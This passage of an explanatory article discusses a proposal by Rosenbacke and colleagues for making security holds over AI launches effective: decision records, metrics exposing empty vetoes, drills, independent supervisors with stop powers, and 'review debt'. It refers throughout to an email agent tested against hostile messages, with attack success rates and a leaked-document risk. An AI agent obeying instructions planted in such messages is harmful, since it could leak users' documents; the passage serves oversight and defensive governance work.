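| Launch day | Product head | Starts the limited release | Model version, permissions, test of the off switch |
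| Day 10 | Security engineer on duty | Withdraws the agent | 7 successes in 100; times of the alarm and the shutdown |
| Day 19 | Chief operating officer | Restores the limited release | 1 success in 300; new override and expiry date |

This resembles the record that Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend, which would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. People would have to write down their challenges before the decision, since an objection added later could not have changed it. The public would see a summary without the challengers' names, which would make it safer for junior staff to object.

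The dispute took a week but did not delay the launch, because the tests came early enough to leave time for it. The same hold two days before launch would have forced the company to postpone the launch or rush the decision. Deadlines also limit how long an overcautious reviewer can block a product without agreement from someone more senior.

Fear of blame can make everyone too cautious, including the chief operating officer. If the agent leaks a document during the limited release, Rosenbacke and colleagues would have the company check whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence and whether the executive had answered the CISO's warning in writing. They compare judging people only by results to judging surgeons by their patients' death rates, which gives surgeons a reason to refuse the sickest patients.

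### Signs of an empty veto

Suppose three companies each launch 200 products and updates in a year, and all three say that security can hold any launch.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Launches that security reviewed | 190 | 190 | 80 |
| Launches that reviewers challenged | 40 | 40 | 16 |
| Launches changed after a challenge | 35 | 2 | 15 |
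| Holds | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Holds that an executive overrode | 1 | 6 | 0 |

A and B have the same number of holds, but B's security team has almost no power. Executives at B overrode every hold, and only two of the 40 challenges changed anything. C's team has real power over the products it sees, since 15 of its 16 challenges led to a change and nobody overrode the team. But 120 launches never reached it. C could find these launches by comparing those listed in its release software with the security team's reviews.

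The count of changed launches is easy to inflate. A product team could reword a warning and count it as a change, or a reviewer could raise trivial objections that the team readily accepts. The company should therefore record what changed and test whether the change fixed the fault. In the email agent's case, removing attachments cut the successful attacks from nine to four, so the challenge helped but the agent still failed.

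The length of each hold also matters, as does the number of expired overrides that executives renew. If one executive signs most of the overrides and renews them all, the expiry dates have no effect. These figures can also show that a team is too strict. If reviewers held 80 of 200 launches and found a serious fault in only five, they would have real power but be using it badly.

A company that rarely needs a hold can run a drill to test whether holds work. A reviewer places a hold on a practice release, and an engineer who doesn't know about the drill tries to ship it. If the release software lets it through, the hold doesn't work. The company can also test the override by checking whether the named executive can be reached and decides before the deadline. Someone from outside the security and product teams should watch, since both teams have reasons to report success.

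### Outside supervisors and impatient rivals

Even when a security team passes these tests, the company still pays its members and can dismiss them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each leading AI developer to accept an independent team of supervisors with the same access as employees. Developers would pay into a shared fund, so that no company paid its own supervisors directly. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive.

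The supervisors could halt only actions on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents operate outside an isolated test environment. They would raise a concern first with a named senior person, then with the company's board, and finally with an independent body. Each step would have a time limit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such a power for outside evaluators.

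Independent supervisors would still need the developer to show them its systems, and many people with the right skills would have worked for a developer or hope to. Supervisors might also hesitate to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that this case counts against their own proposal. They also list 50 older safeguards, from football referees to flight recorders, but say these are illustrations and don't prove that the same methods would work for AI. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

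Supervisors also need time. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 20 days and one team needs 30 days to check each. After 120 days the developer has finished six models, but the team has checked only three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". The developer could clear it by adding a second team or by accepting worse reviews, so the times alone don't show whether the checking is adequate. The developer should also state in advance which checks it must finish before it starts the next model or releases the current one.

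The hardest objection is that a developer that lets outsiders stop its work could fall behind one that doesn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest starting with publication, which any developer can do alone without slowing down. Developers can easily accept this step, largely because it doesn't let anyone stop their work. The power to stop would come later, in a contract that takes effect only when enough developers have signed. If five developers are each willing to accept supervision as long as at least three others do, such a contract lets them all agree without any of them going first.

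The contract does not deal with a developer that stays out and gains from the others' delays. A company that has signed could also withdraw when a stop becomes expensive, or move the work to a country where the contract doesn't apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, insurers and customers will insist on supervision, but they expect that lasting control of the most powerful systems will need a law.

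The maker of an email agent faces a milder version of this problem. If a rival launches first, a limited release still lets the company enter the market on time and learn from 2,000 customers, without exposing most of its users to a fault it hasn't fixed. It will lose some sales to a rival that supports attachments at launch. How much that matters depends on whether customers ask how the rival's agent handles hostile messages.
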